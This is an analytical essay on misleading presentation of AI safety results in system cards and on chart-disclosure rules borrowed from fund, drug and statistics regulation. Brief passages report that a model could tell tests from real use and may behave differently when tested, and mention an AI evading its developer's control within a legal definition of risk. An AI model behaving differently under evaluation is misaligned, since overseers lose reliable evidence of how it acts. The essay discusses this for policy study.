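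The note could read: "We chose these prompts because Claude Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate on them, so its bar exaggerates its weakness compared with the other models." Lisnic and colleagues recommend making such warnings a prominent visual part of the chart, so that they stay with it when people share it. Anthropic could also have hatched the affected bar. Better still, it could have left Opus 4.6 out of the comparison or added a panel with unfiltered prompts, because readers of a note still have to guess how far to correct the bar.

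### Other faults that begin before the drawing

A test may not measure the risk named in its title. In the summary of the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic says the model's honesty when it works as an agent is "markedly improved", and gives its reporting of flawed code as an example. In the section on such tests, the company calls them relatively simple "toy" evaluations. They are also short, so they reveal less about the long tasks in which the model is most likely to leave out something important. A board could see a bar chart of the results that follows every rule and still learn little about how the model would behave during a week of unsupervised work. Anthropic's test of influence campaigns has a similar weakness, because its targets were simulated people.

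Safeguards can change what a figure measures. Unless otherwise noted, Anthropic's cards report tests of the final model with its safeguards on. Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of the company's cyber tests without safeguards, but the two performed about the same with them. On one test, safeguards cut the score of Opus 4.8 from 78.8% to 1.0%. The lower score is relevant to what an ordinary customer can do with the product, but a board also needs the higher one to judge the risk that someone steals the model or finds a way past the safeguards.

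A developer can also show only the tests that favour its new model, which is a different problem from leaving runs out of a single test. If the new model is exactly as safe as the old one, it will still score better on about half of 20 tests by chance. A chart of only those tests would show an improvement in every panel. Error bars would show that most of these improvements could be noise, but if the tests are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one would look like a statistically significant improvement. A board needs a list of every test the developer ran in order to judge the selection.

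There seems to be no count of how often AI developers select tests this way. The closest evidence is from the pandemic study, in which Lisnic and colleagues found cherry-picking in 40% of posts opposing health measures and 28% of posts supporting them. The people posting were trying to win public arguments, so these percentages don't estimate how common cherry-picking is in system cards. But the 28% figure does show that people select data even when defending a well-supported conclusion.

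Finally, a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8, when asked, could tell tests from real use with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. A low failure rate in testing may therefore be a less reliable guide to how a model behaves in use.

### Could a compliant chart make readers less careful?

Critics of chart rules could also argue that compliance would make these faults more dangerous. A director who sees that a figure meets a standard may assume that someone has checked the test as well. A reviewer with only an hour may use it to confirm that axes start at zero and error bars have labels, because those questions have definite answers. A developer that can no longer exaggerate with an axis may put more effort into choosing a flattering comparison.

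The evidence for this worry is thin. Lisnic and colleagues speculate that a well-designed chart with a subtle reasoning flaw may be harder to debunk than a badly designed one, because readers can point to a bad axis and read the correct values for themselves. On that view, a visible fault can serve as a warning, just as one reversed caption in the Mythos Preview card led a reader to the other. But a board can't rely on a weak test being presented with a visible fault.

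Automatic checks could encourage the same kind of box-ticking. In *When Visuals Aren't the Problem*, Lalai, Shah and colleagues tested eight AI models on real charts paired with captions, some of them misleading. On a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed errors and false alarms lower the score, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.63 on design errors and 0.52 on reasoning errors. All the other models also did worse on reasoning errors, and the models often flagged sound charts. Newer models may do better, but even a very good automatic check would have trouble with the Mythos Preview filter unless the check could also read the text or the test data.

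A rule doesn't have to catch every fault to be worthwhile. Starting a bar at zero takes a developer almost no effort, and anyone can check it in a few seconds. A general ban on "misleading" charts would be much harder to apply. When four people rated 400 of the pandemic posts for deceptiveness, their agreement scored only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67. Narrow rules avoid most disputes over what counts as deceptive, and they remove errors that the experiments show can mislead even trained readers.

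Supporters also argue that rules against distortion make the remaining faults easier to see, because readers can question the test without first checking whether the chart is drawn correctly. This is only partly convincing, since an honest axis doesn't reveal that the prompts were filtered. Rules on labels and disclosure can help much more if they require developers to state on the figure how they chose the prompts and whether safeguards were on, because readers can then ask about both.

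Lisnic, Lex and Kogan (2024), in *'Yeah, this graph doesn't show that'*, found that misleading posts about pandemic charts drew more replies pointing out fallacies and missing caveats than posts that interpreted charts accurately. Those replies came from a large public audience, some of whom knew the subject. A safety board has only a few members, who may all have the same gaps in their knowledge.

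### What evidence would settle the argument?

Researchers could test the worry about false assurance by giving people with board experience a set of safety results containing a planted fault, such as a filtered comparison or a test that doesn't measure the risk named in its title. Some would see the results in charts that follow the rules, and others in charts with truncated axes and missing labels. Half of each group would also see a statement that the figures meet a recognised standard. The researchers would record who noticed the fault, who asked for more testing and who approved the release.

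If people who saw the statement missed the fault more often, the critics would be right about certification. If people missed the fault more often when the charts were well drawn, even without the statement, the critics would have a stronger case against the rules themselves. If well-drawn charts helped people find the fault, the reply would be right. The experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share who find the fault. AI companies have too few directors for that, so the researchers would have to recruit from hospitals, banks and other organisations.

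Independent reviewers could also audit a random sample of figures from system cards to find out which faults are most common. They would need access to the test data, and would record every fault in the drawing, the test and the choice of results. Chart rules would deserve priority if most of the serious faults were in the drawing, but if most began earlier, as the pandemic study suggests, reviewers should spend most of their time on the tests. Repeating the audit after a rule took effect would show whether developers had moved the exaggeration from the axis to the choice of test.

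## Have other regulated fields made chart rules binding, and did they work?

Fund managers in the European Union must draw one of their charts to a legal specification that includes where the bars start. American drug companies face a general ban on misleading graphs but decide for themselves how to draw them. In other fields, the check on charts comes from competitors' complaints, public criticism or a regulator with access to the data. There is much more evidence about what these rules require than about whether they have improved decisions.

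### The European fund chart

From July 2011, managers of UCITS, a type of fund that firms can sell to the public across the EU, had to summarise each fund in no more than two A4 pages. For most funds, the summary had to include a bar chart of yearly returns. An annex to *Commission Regulation (EU) No 583/2010* (2010) contains five rules for drawing the chart.

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
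| The vertical scale is linear, not logarithmic | Equal changes in return that take up unequal space |
| The scale suits the span of the bars and does not compress them | A volatile fund that looks steady |
| The horizontal axis sits at 0% | Bars whose length does not match the return |
| Each bar has its return printed on a label | Readers having to guess the value |
| Returns have one decimal place | False precision |

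The rule against compression is unusual, because most chart rules address exaggeration. Suppose a fund's returns range from −3% to 6%. On a chart ten centimetres tall with an axis from −100% to 100%, that range takes up 4.5 millimetres, and the fund looks almost perfectly steady. With an axis from −5% to 10%, the same range takes up six centimetres.

But fitting the scale to each fund makes funds harder to compare, although the regulation is meant to help investors compare them. Suppose a bond fund's returns range from −2% to 4%, and a share fund's returns follow the same pattern but range from −20% to 40%. Both charts can follow all five rules and look identical except for the printed numbers, even though the share fund's returns vary ten times as much. A common scale would show the difference, but it would flatten the bond fund's bars.

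The regulation also controls which results go on the chart. A manager has to show the last ten years, so the manager of a fund that lost 18% in the first of those years cannot start the chart a year later. A year without data stays blank. A fund less than five years old still uses a five-year layout, which makes its short history obvious. If the fund has a benchmark, such as a stock index, the chart shows a bar for the benchmark beside each of the fund's bars. If the fund changes its strategy, the old results stay on the chart with a warning that they come from circumstances that no longer apply. A manager can use simulated results only in a few cases, and has to state on the chart that they are simulated.

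The document also gives the fund a risk category from 1 to 7, based on how much its value has varied. The European Commission bans using colours to distinguish the categories. The manager must keep records of the calculation for at least five years. The manager must also explain briefly why the fund is in its category and state that the lowest category is not free of risk, which is more explanation than most AI risk scorecards give.

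The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2268* (2021), which covers a wider range of retail investments, including some insurance products, later repeated the five drawing rules word for word. Under this regulation, however, the chart no longer has to appear in the short document that investors receive. The document only has to say how many years of results are available and where to find them, so the drawing rules don't help investors who don't follow the link.

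### The American fund chart

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, requires a similar chart near the front of a fund's prospectus. The 2012 version of the SEC's *Form N-1A*, which sets out what a prospectus must contain, has detailed instructions about the chart's data but none about its axis.

| | EU fund chart | US fund chart |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Last 10 years | Last 10 calendar years, or the life of a younger fund |
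| Axis | Linear, with bars from 0% and a fitted scale | No specific rule |
| Numbers | On each bar | Beside each bar |
| Comparison with the market | A bar beside each of the fund's bars, if the fund refers to a benchmark | A separate table of average returns |
| Short-term losses | Not shown | Best and worst quarter, below the chart |
| Major change | After a change of strategy, old results stay with a warning | After a change of adviser, the chart may start with the new one, under certain conditions |

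When a fund hires a new investment adviser, there is a reasonable case for leaving the old results off its chart, because the new adviser is not responsible for them. But this would also let a fund with a bad record clear its chart by replacing its adviser. The European rule for a change of strategy avoids this problem by keeping the old bars and labelling them.

When the SEC adopted the chart in 1998, some commenters wanted quarterly bars because annual returns can hide sharp falls. A fund that loses 20% in one quarter and gains 31% over the other three finishes the year up about 5%, and its annual bar shows only the gain. The SEC thought the 40 bars needed for ten years of quarterly returns would make the chart too complex, so it kept the annual bars but also required funds to state their best and worst quarterly returns in the period. Reporting the worst category's failure rate beside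 the average would be a similar compromise.

### A general ban in drug advertising

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates prescription drug advertisements under *21 CFR Part 202*, which lists 20 practices that make an advertisement misleading or otherwise unlawful, and 13 that "may" do so. The provision on graphs is in the second, weaker list. An advertisement may be misleading if a table or graph distorts how the products or variables in a study compare, or how they changed. The only example is a graph with unlabelled axes that creates a misleading impression. A truncated axis could also fall under this provision, but the text does not mention one and the FDA has no template for graphs in these advertisements, so it has to judge each case.

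The stronger list does include misleading "pictorial or other graphic matter". Much of the regulation, though, concerns faults that arise before anyone draws a graph. An advertiser can break the rules by choosing information that makes a drug look safer than the evidence supports, by pooling results from dissimilar studies, or by using a finding of "no significant difference" to deny that a real difference may exist. An AI developer could misuse a finding of "no significant increase" in a failure rate in the same way. Quoting an average without the range of variation around it is on the weaker list.

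The FDA also does not accept that a brief true statement in one part of an advertisement corrects a misleading statement in another. Under a similar rule for system cards, the accurate text below the reversed captions in the Claude Mythos Preview card would not have excused the captions.

In a 2025 enforcement case, the FDA's advertising office criticised a web page for Lytgobi, a treatment for a bile duct cancer, but not for how the company had drawn its graphs. The page included a *Kaplan-Meier curve*, which shows the share of patients who have not yet had a particular event, in this case cancer growth or death. According to Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities* (2026), the vertical axis was labelled "Progression-free Survival (%)" and the horizontal axis "Months". The page also gave a median of 9.0 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.9 to 13.1.

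The trial gave every patient the drug and had no comparison group. Citeline's *Physician Communication That Combined Results Of Unrelated Studies Gets Rebuke* explains that such a trial cannot support claims about survival. Without a comparison group, a reader cannot tell whether the drug delayed the cancer or the patients had slow-growing tumours. The curve had labelled axes and the page stated the uncertainty, so the curve would probably have passed a checklist on how to draw charts, but the FDA could still object under the general ban.

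General bans also give companies less guidance. The FDA sent more than 100 letters about drug promotion in September 2025, according to RAPS's *FDA continues its crackdown on drug advertising with three untitled letters*. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Crackdown on Rx Drug Promotion Ramps Up with Release of Letters* found that, apart from the letters about one drug, the less formal "untitled" letters in one batch called the advertisements false or misleading without citing a specific section of the law or the advertising regulations. In 2026, the agency was judging advertisements by their "net impression," so an advertisement could be misleading even if every statement in it was accurate, as the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *Gimme Shelter* explains.

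A fund manager can check a bar chart against the European rules in a few minutes, but a drug company has to predict how an official will react to its whole advertisement. The FDA reduces this problem by letting companies submit an advertisement for comment before they publish it. The same option would suit an AI developer who is unsure about a safety figure.

### Competitors who check the axis

The National Advertising Division (NAD), a US self-regulatory body that mostly handles complaints between competitors, has criticised the axes of particular charts. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Misleading Advertising* describes three of its decisions.

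In 2016, the NAD recommended that the animal-health company Zoetis stop using a graph that compared two treatments for parasites in dogs. The part of the vertical axis from 0 to 70 was shorter than the part from 70 to 100, so each point above 70 took up more than 2.3 times the height of a point below it. This made the gap between two highly effective products look larger.

The NAD's decisions about Colgate toothpaste in 2012 and Unilever antiperspirants in 2015 concerned graphs that cut off the top of the scale. One Unilever graph ran from 0 to 3, although the study's scale ran to 10, so every gap was 3.3 times as tall as on the full scale. The lie factor does not detect this, but the NAD concluded that the graphs "dramatically overstate the performance differences".

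The NAD's reasoning works for a scale where products can plausibly score anywhere from bottom to top, but not for a chart of rare AI failures.

The NAD only recommends changes, so its decisions are not binding like the fund rules. But it hears complaints from competitors, who usually have the expertise to spot a flattering scale and a reason to object to it, and AI regulators might want that advantage. Competitors are less useful when the whole industry benefits from the same flattering measure.

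### When the regulator can draw its own figures

In drug approval, the FDA receives data from the trials and its reviewers can draw their own standard safety figures, so the agency does not have to depend on the company's charts.

Suppose 200 patients take a new drug, 200 take an older one, and ten in each group have a serious side effect. The company could accurately draw two bars at 5%. But if it followed patients on the new drug for six months and patients on the older one for a year, the yearly rates would be 10% for the new drug and 5% for the older one, assuming the risk stays constant. A reviewer with the data can see how long each patient took part and redraw the comparison, but one with only the chart might not know that anything was missing.

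A regulator with the results of every AI test run could do something similar. It could plot failures instead of refusals, separate the categories behind an average, or calculate the interval for a difference between two models. Rules about the developer's axes would then matter much less to it than rules about the data, because it could redraw a chart but could not plot a test run that the developer left out. It would need records of the prompts, the model version, the safeguards and the failed runs, in a format that let it compare companies.

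Access to the data cannot fix a poor test either. If the developer had picked prompts that an older model tended to fail, the regulator would have to ask for different prompts or run its own test.

The FDA still needs its advertising rules because the doctors and patients who see a company's graphs don't have the trial data. AI companies' boards are in an intermediate position because they can ask staff to redraw a figure, but they have to suspect a problem first, and the staff who redraw it may work for the managers who presented it.

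### Correcting a government's charts

In Britain, a regulator's public criticism has led the government to be more open about the data behind its charts, but too late to affect their original audience. On October 31, 2020, two senior government advisers presented slides about Covid-19 before the prime minister announced new restrictions for England. In one projection, deaths could reach 4,000 a day without further action.

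The Office for Statistics Regulation, the regulatory arm of the UK Statistics Authority, criticised the government for not releasing the data and assumptions behind that projection (Osborne, 2020, *Sir Patrick Vallance publicly warned over use of ‘reasonable worst-case scenario’*). The regulator wrote in *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* that the sources for the slides came out three days after the slides. Other projections from the same briefing contained errors. According to the Jersey Evening Post, the government lowered the top of its ranges, which had been nearly 9,000 a day for hospital admissions and 1,400 a day for deaths.

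The regulator wrote to Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, on November 5, the day the restrictions began. The next day, Vallance agreed in *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19* (2020) that timely publication was important. On November 9, a health minister told the House of Lords that the regulator was "100% right" (Hansard, *Monday 9th November 2020*, 2020). He added in the same debate that the complaint was about material the government had not published at the time, rather than the statistics themselves (Hansard, *Covid-19*, 2020).

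That distinction is fair when applied to the regulator's complaint. But outsiders could not properly check the projections until they had the data and assumptions, and by then the government had announced its decision. Similarly, an AI regulator that criticised a system card a week after release might improve the next card or persuade the developer to restrict the model, but could not change what the board knew when it approved the release.

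### Did the rules change the charts?

Drug advertisements suggest that a general ban alone does not prevent distorted graphs. Advertisements in the 1999 issues of ten American medical journals included 74 scientific graphs. The FDA's rule was already in force, but 36% of the graphs distorted the numbers, and only 4% showed confidence intervals for their summary measures.

More recent advertisements look better. Among 140 data displays in advertisements to health professionals from 2009 onwards, about half were complex, such as survival curves, and reviewers found no distortion or errors in them. This does not show that enforcement solved the problem, because the two counts used different samples and criteria. The FDA also paid for the later count. The charts may have improved for other reasons, such as better software or stricter internal review.

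Voluntary standards have produced mixed results too. *Pharmaceutical brochures in Lebanon* compared 60 brochures with recommendations from the World Health Organization. Of the 17 with graphs, ten had graphs that were simple to read and had labelled axes, and nine reproduced the original graphs exactly. Only two gave both the confidence interval and the statistical power, which is a study's chance of detecting a real effect.

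Company annual reports are a useful comparison because accounting rules cover their numbers much more closely than their graphs. Accounting researchers, including Vivien Beattie and Michael Jones, have studied these graphs for decades. *Graphical integrity issues in open access publications* notes that such research has found distorted graphs and truncated bars, and that some studies found these could greatly mislead readers. Auditing the figures evidently does not guarantee that they are graphed fairly. But comparing annual reports with drug advertisements cannot isolate the effect of a chart rule, since the companies, readers and kinds of graph all differ.

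The European fund template should be easier to enforce than any of these standards because an inspector can check whether the bars start at 0% without judging the designer's intentions. But high compliance would show only that managers had followed the instructions.

### Did readers decide better?

The SEC had good evidence that investors wanted its bar chart. Focus group participants found it helpful for evaluating and comparing funds. The SEC also reported that over 75% of the individual investors who responded to an earlier consultation favoured a bar chart showing how much a fund's returns varied. In *Institute Offers Recommendations on Improving Risk Disclosure* (1996), the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, also asked for a ten-year bar graph in every prospectus.

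People can like a chart without making better choices with it. Those who respond to a consultation may also be more interested in charts than most investors. The SEC acknowledged that investors define risk in many ways and do not all equate it with variable returns. Someone who fears losing all their savings may need different information from someone who dislikes a year of uneven returns.

The European Commission justified its 2010 rules mainly by the need for consistent documents that investors could compare. The regulation cites no test of whether the chart led people to choose more suitable funds. A proper test would give investors a goal, such as saving for a house in three years, show them the same fund data with and without the required format, and record which fund they chose. Asking them to read a value from a bar would test comprehension, which is necessary for a good decision but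 doesn't guarantee one.

A prominent, well-drawn chart may also lead readers to give its subject too much weight. The EU requires a warning beside the fund chart that past performance is not a reliable guide to the future, but an investor may find the chart's ten clear bars more persuasive. A safety board could likewise give too much weight to a clear chart of an old benchmark that provides little information about the newest model.

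The evidence on the drug rules has a similar gap. The counts of distorted graphs are some evidence of how advertisers behaved, but not of whether doctors prescribed more appropriately when the graphs were accurate. The case for binding chart rules therefore still depends heavily on the experiments in which truncated axes and missing error bars distorted people's judgements. These other fields add evidence that such rules are practical, but little that they improve decisions.

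### What carries over to AI safety figures

The European template works partly because the regulation sets a single way to calculate a fund's annual return. The calculation uses the value of the fund's assets and assumes that investors reinvest the fund's income. The Commission could therefore keep the same five drawing rules from 2010 to 2021.

AI safety results have no equivalent. One figure may show failures, another may show refusals, and a third may show how long a model took to find a software flaw. Developers also replace tests that have become too easy. Copying the fund template would make some figures worse. Rounding to one decimal place would turn failure rates of 0.04% and 0.01% into 0.0%, and a linear axis can make rare failures too small to read.

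The rules about history and missing data are easier to adapt. A developer could show the same test for its last several models, leave a gap for any model it did not test, and mark the point where the test or the safeguards changed. This would prevent the developer from starting the chart just after a bad result. Another useful rule in the American form requires a fund that replaces the market index in its performance table to explain why and show both the old index and the new one.

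Suppose a developer's last three models failed 4%, 3% and 2% of the prompts in a test. The developer then switches to a harder test, and its newest model fails 5%. A chart that continued the same series would show the failure rate more than doubling, from 2% to 5%. If the developer also ran the previous model on the harder test and it failed 6%, the chart could show that the new model was slightly safer. Switching to an easier test could hide a decline in safety in the same way.

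An AI developer can usually run an old model on a new test, so when a test changes, a rule for safety figures could require results from at least one model on both the old and new versions. The fund rules can only require a warning label, because a fund manager cannot go back and invest last year's money under this year's strategy. An AI developer would have to keep the old model available and pay for the extra runs, which would cost little for a short automated test but more for a trial with human participants.

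## What do AI reporting rules require of figures now, and what could be added?

The AI reporting rules in the European Union, California and New York cover what a developer reports and leave the presentation almost entirely to the developer. For example, they don't specify where the bars on a chart should start. Voluntary standards are more specific about statistics and labels.

### What the EU Code requires

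The most detailed duties are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its chapter on safety and security covers models that could pose "systemic risk", meaning serious harm on a large scale. Measure 7.3 lists what a signatory's Model Report has to document. For test results, it requires:

- all results of evaluations that are relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks
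- how the developer ran and scored each evaluation, what tasks it used and how it brought out the model's abilities
- how the scores compare with human baselines, where applicable, and across versions of the model and test settings
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks for them

The word "all" leaves little room for selective reporting, although the developer decides which results are relevant. The samples have to be random, so a developer cannot pick five flattering ones, but five samples can miss grading errors. If a grader got 10% of a test's cases wrong, five random samples would include at least one error 41% of the time. If it got 1% wrong, the chance would be about 5%, and the AI Office would need 299 samples for a 95% chance of seeing an error.

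The Code is vaguer about statistics. Its appendix on evaluations requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which includes *internal validity*, meaning the results are accurate in the test setting. The glossary mentions large enough samples and measures of statistical significance and power, but only as examples of how to demonstrate validity, so a signatory could use other methods and report a score without an error bar.

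Measurement error has more legal effect in another appendix, which lets a developer avoid some duties, such as publishing a summary of the Model Report, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The Code does not define "negligible". On a benchmark of 200 questions where both models score about 50%, the 95% margin for the difference is almost ten percentage points, so the new model could be considerably better at something dangerous even if the scores are equal. Signatories choose the width of their safety margin, though it must be wide enough to allow for such errors.

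Nothing in the Code's measures, glossary or requirements for rigorous evaluations concerns the axes, labels or proportions of a chart. A bar chart with a truncated axis would probably comply, as long as the report contained the results. Measure 3.4 lets signatories express a risk as a single word, such as "moderate", or as a risk matrix, although these formats can rank risks wrongly.

When a signatory updates a Model Report, the Code requires it to include a change log giving the date, the version number, and how and why the report changed. Such a log would have shown the revisions to GPT-6 Astra's scores, but the rule does not cover launch posts.

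The AI Office normally gets access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must give the developer's reasons for going ahead but need not include the test results, so the regulator could have the reasons for up to three weeks before it gets the figures meant to support them.

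Signatories must also make a board, a board committee or another suitable body responsible for overseeing systemic risk, and someone must assure that body that the company's processes are adequate. The Code does not specify which results the body should see.

The Code is voluntary because developers can comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the act against these developers from August 2, 2026.

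### Could a distorted chart break the law in California or New York?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, which they can do in a system card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law also bans "any materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk.

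Unlike the FDA's rule on drug advertisements, the ban does not mention charts, so a court would have to decide whether a chart can be a statement. There is a good argument that it can, because a developer that publishes a bar chart is telling readers how two models compare. Because the law covers misleading statements as well as false ones, accurate numbers above the bars might not be a complete defence.

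Most bad charts would still fall outside the ban because of their subject. The law, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A chart of how often a model gives instructions for a biological weapon would fall within this definition, but a chart of hallucination rates probably would not.

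The distortion would also have to be material, which roughly means large enough to affect someone's judgement of the risk. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, notes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception would probably protect most honest mistakes.

An analysis by the California Legislature confirms that a large developer can face a civil penalty for a prohibited statement. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue, according to PolicyRisk. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

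New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the basic contents of the act's transparency report, which include the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but no test results. The act bans misleading statements in much the same way as California's law. New York's attorney general enforces the act, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*.

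According to National Law Review, an earlier version of the New York ban covered "omissions" as well as statements, but only when the developer acted knowingly. Neither omissions nor the knowledge requirement appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the amended ban. Prosecutors may therefore find it easier to act when a developer carelessly presents a misleading chart, but harder to act when it leaves a chart out altogether. A court could still find a chart misleading because of what the developer left out of it.

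### What STREAM adds

The voluntary STREAM standard gives the most specific guidance on presenting results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting the whole criterion. Four of the criteria apply most directly to figures.

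| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | The most suitable ones, usually the mean or maximum | A reason for the choice, and results in text, a table or a graph "with clear text labelling" |
| Uncertainty | A standard error, or a confidence interval with its level | The number of runs, and the same kind of labelling |
| Other test conditions | Results with major changes, such as different safeguards, or a statement that the developer did not test any | Summary statistics for those conditions, or a reason for not testing them |
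| Test cases | The number of cases | If the developer used part of a longer test, the length of the full test and how it chose the cases |

A confidence interval for a model's average score does not show how high the model scored in its best run. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues describe a model that averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, but scores 68.8% in its best run. A persistent attacker might care about that best score.

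STREAM's only requirement for how a graph looks is that its text labels are clear. A designer could start the bars at 40% instead of zero, print the numbers above them and get full credit. STREAM also covers only the quality of reporting, so a report can comply even if the tests behind it are badly flawed.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they assessed, eight were met fully by at least one report, and another eight were met only partly. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question and stating what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

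Individual tests met fewer criteria than that total suggests. One test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and another met eight of 22. No test in the Claude report met more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report met more than five of 19. The developers also left out different information. For a virology test that all three used, Google gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled intervals.

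Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and showed that the new model was somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues redrew the chart with human experts' scores, it showed the model ahead of the experts on three tests and possibly level with them on the other three. The EU Code's requirement to compare scores with human baselines should reveal such results, whereas rules about axes would not. The redrawn chart is also flawed, because the experts answered a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

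The format of that test also hid an improvement. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so a correctly drawn chart of the results would have two equal bars. On the version the test's designers recommend, in which the model has to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

All three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so they do not show whether developers would follow it. The grading also involved judgement. Reed and colleagues thought reports were becoming more detailed.

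### One record for two kinds of reader

STREAM produces one document for everyone, whereas *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) offers two views of the same record. Its public database combines results from developers, leaderboards and other sources, and covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. The design is based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who build, run or use evaluations.

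The research view lists missing settings and differences between tests. The default summary view is for regulators and other non-specialists. If the record lacks prompting details, for instance, it displays the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It also includes short notes on what the test measures, its main caveat and its intended use, as well as a note on whether higher scores rank higher, which Anthropic's reversed captions lacked.

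In the database, the records for 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues also looked at 180 combinations of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outside tester. The developers supplied none of the basic settings, while the outside testers supplied 16.6% of them on average.

In 94 of the 181 cases where more than one organisation reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the database's 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be noise, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error. If the threshold means five percentage points, scores from two 200-question tests of a model that is right 80% of the time would differ by more than that about a fifth of the time by chance.

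The people interviewed liked the cards, but Reuel and colleagues have not yet systematically tested whether the cards help readers understand results better. The cards make gaps visible but have no grades or penalties, so it is up to readers to object.

### Can software check the charts?

For *Is this chart lying to me?*, Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025) collected 2,604 real charts, about 70% of them misleading, and labelled 12 types of fault. These included truncated axes and bars that do not match their printed values. The researchers then asked AI models to find the faults from the images. The two best models, both from OpenAI, produced these results, with the false alarms calculated from the published accuracy and the mix of charts:

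| Model | Misleading charts flagged | Sound charts wrongly flagged | Misleading charts with exactly the right faults named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 39% | 54% |
| o3 | 90% | 31% | 59% |

False alarms matter more when most charts are sound. If 5 of the 100 figures in a system card had a fault, GPT-4.1 would, at these rates, flag nearly all five, along with 37 of the 95 sound figures. Only about one warning in nine would be right, and staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

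Both models are now old, and current ones are probably better. The charts also came largely from collections of bad or admired charts, which may be easier or harder to judge than those in a system card. Of 30 sampled errors that GPT-4.1 made on real charts, 14 came from misapplying the definition of a fault and ten from mismeasuring shapes. Newer models may have improved more at measuring than at deciding what counts as misleading, since even people disagree about that. Annotators with PhDs scored only 0.53 for agreement on the faults, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

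A developer has the data behind its charts, so it does not need to rely on software that reads images. Tonglet and colleagues also tested a program that applies fixed rules to the positions and labels on an axis. On computer-generated charts, when given exact information about the axes, 99.7% of the program's warnings were right, but it caught only 52% of the misleading charts, partly because it had rules for six of the 12 faults. When it had to extract the axes from images of real charts, it caught 20%.

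Those rules did not cover bars that don't match their labels, which was the fault in the GPT-5 slide, but simple arithmetic would have caught it. If an axis starts at zero, dividing each bar's height by its printed value should give the same answer for every bar.

Fixed rules can be too strict. A rule against evenly spaced axis marks with unevenly spaced values catches some distorted axes, but taken literally it would also reject every logarithmic scale. Charting software should ask the designer to confirm an unusual choice instead of blocking the chart.

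### Five ways to add rules for figures

Chart rules could come from a company itself, a voluntary standard or the law. Nobody seems to have measured what each would cost, so this comparison is rough.

| Option | What it is best at catching | Main cost | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's house style | Wrong labels, bars and baselines | Staff time before each release | The developer, perhaps at its board's insistence |
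| An extended reporting standard | Missing sample sizes, intervals and selection methods | More documentation and some extra tests | Outside graders, through publicity |
| A regulator's template | Formats that prevent comparison between developers | Keeping the template suited to new tests | The regulator |
| Liability for misleading figures | Serious distortions that a prosecutor can prove | Legal review, lawsuits and more guarded reports | An attorney general and the courts |
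| Submission of data | Errors and flattering choices in the developer's own figures | Secure storage, common formats and expert staff | The regulator, which draws its own charts |

Three faults described earlier show how the options differ: the wrong number on a bar in the GPT-5 slide, the reversed "Dishonesty rate" caption for Claude Mythos Preview, and the comparison that used prompts on which Claude Opus 4.6 tended to fail.

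| Option | GPT-5 slide | Reversed caption | Filtered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| House style | Catches it if slides need a check against the data | Catches it if captions need the same check | Catches it only with a rule on selection |
| Extended standard | Misses it | Probably catches it | Catches it |
| Regulator's template | Misses it | May catch it | Catches it only with a field for selection |
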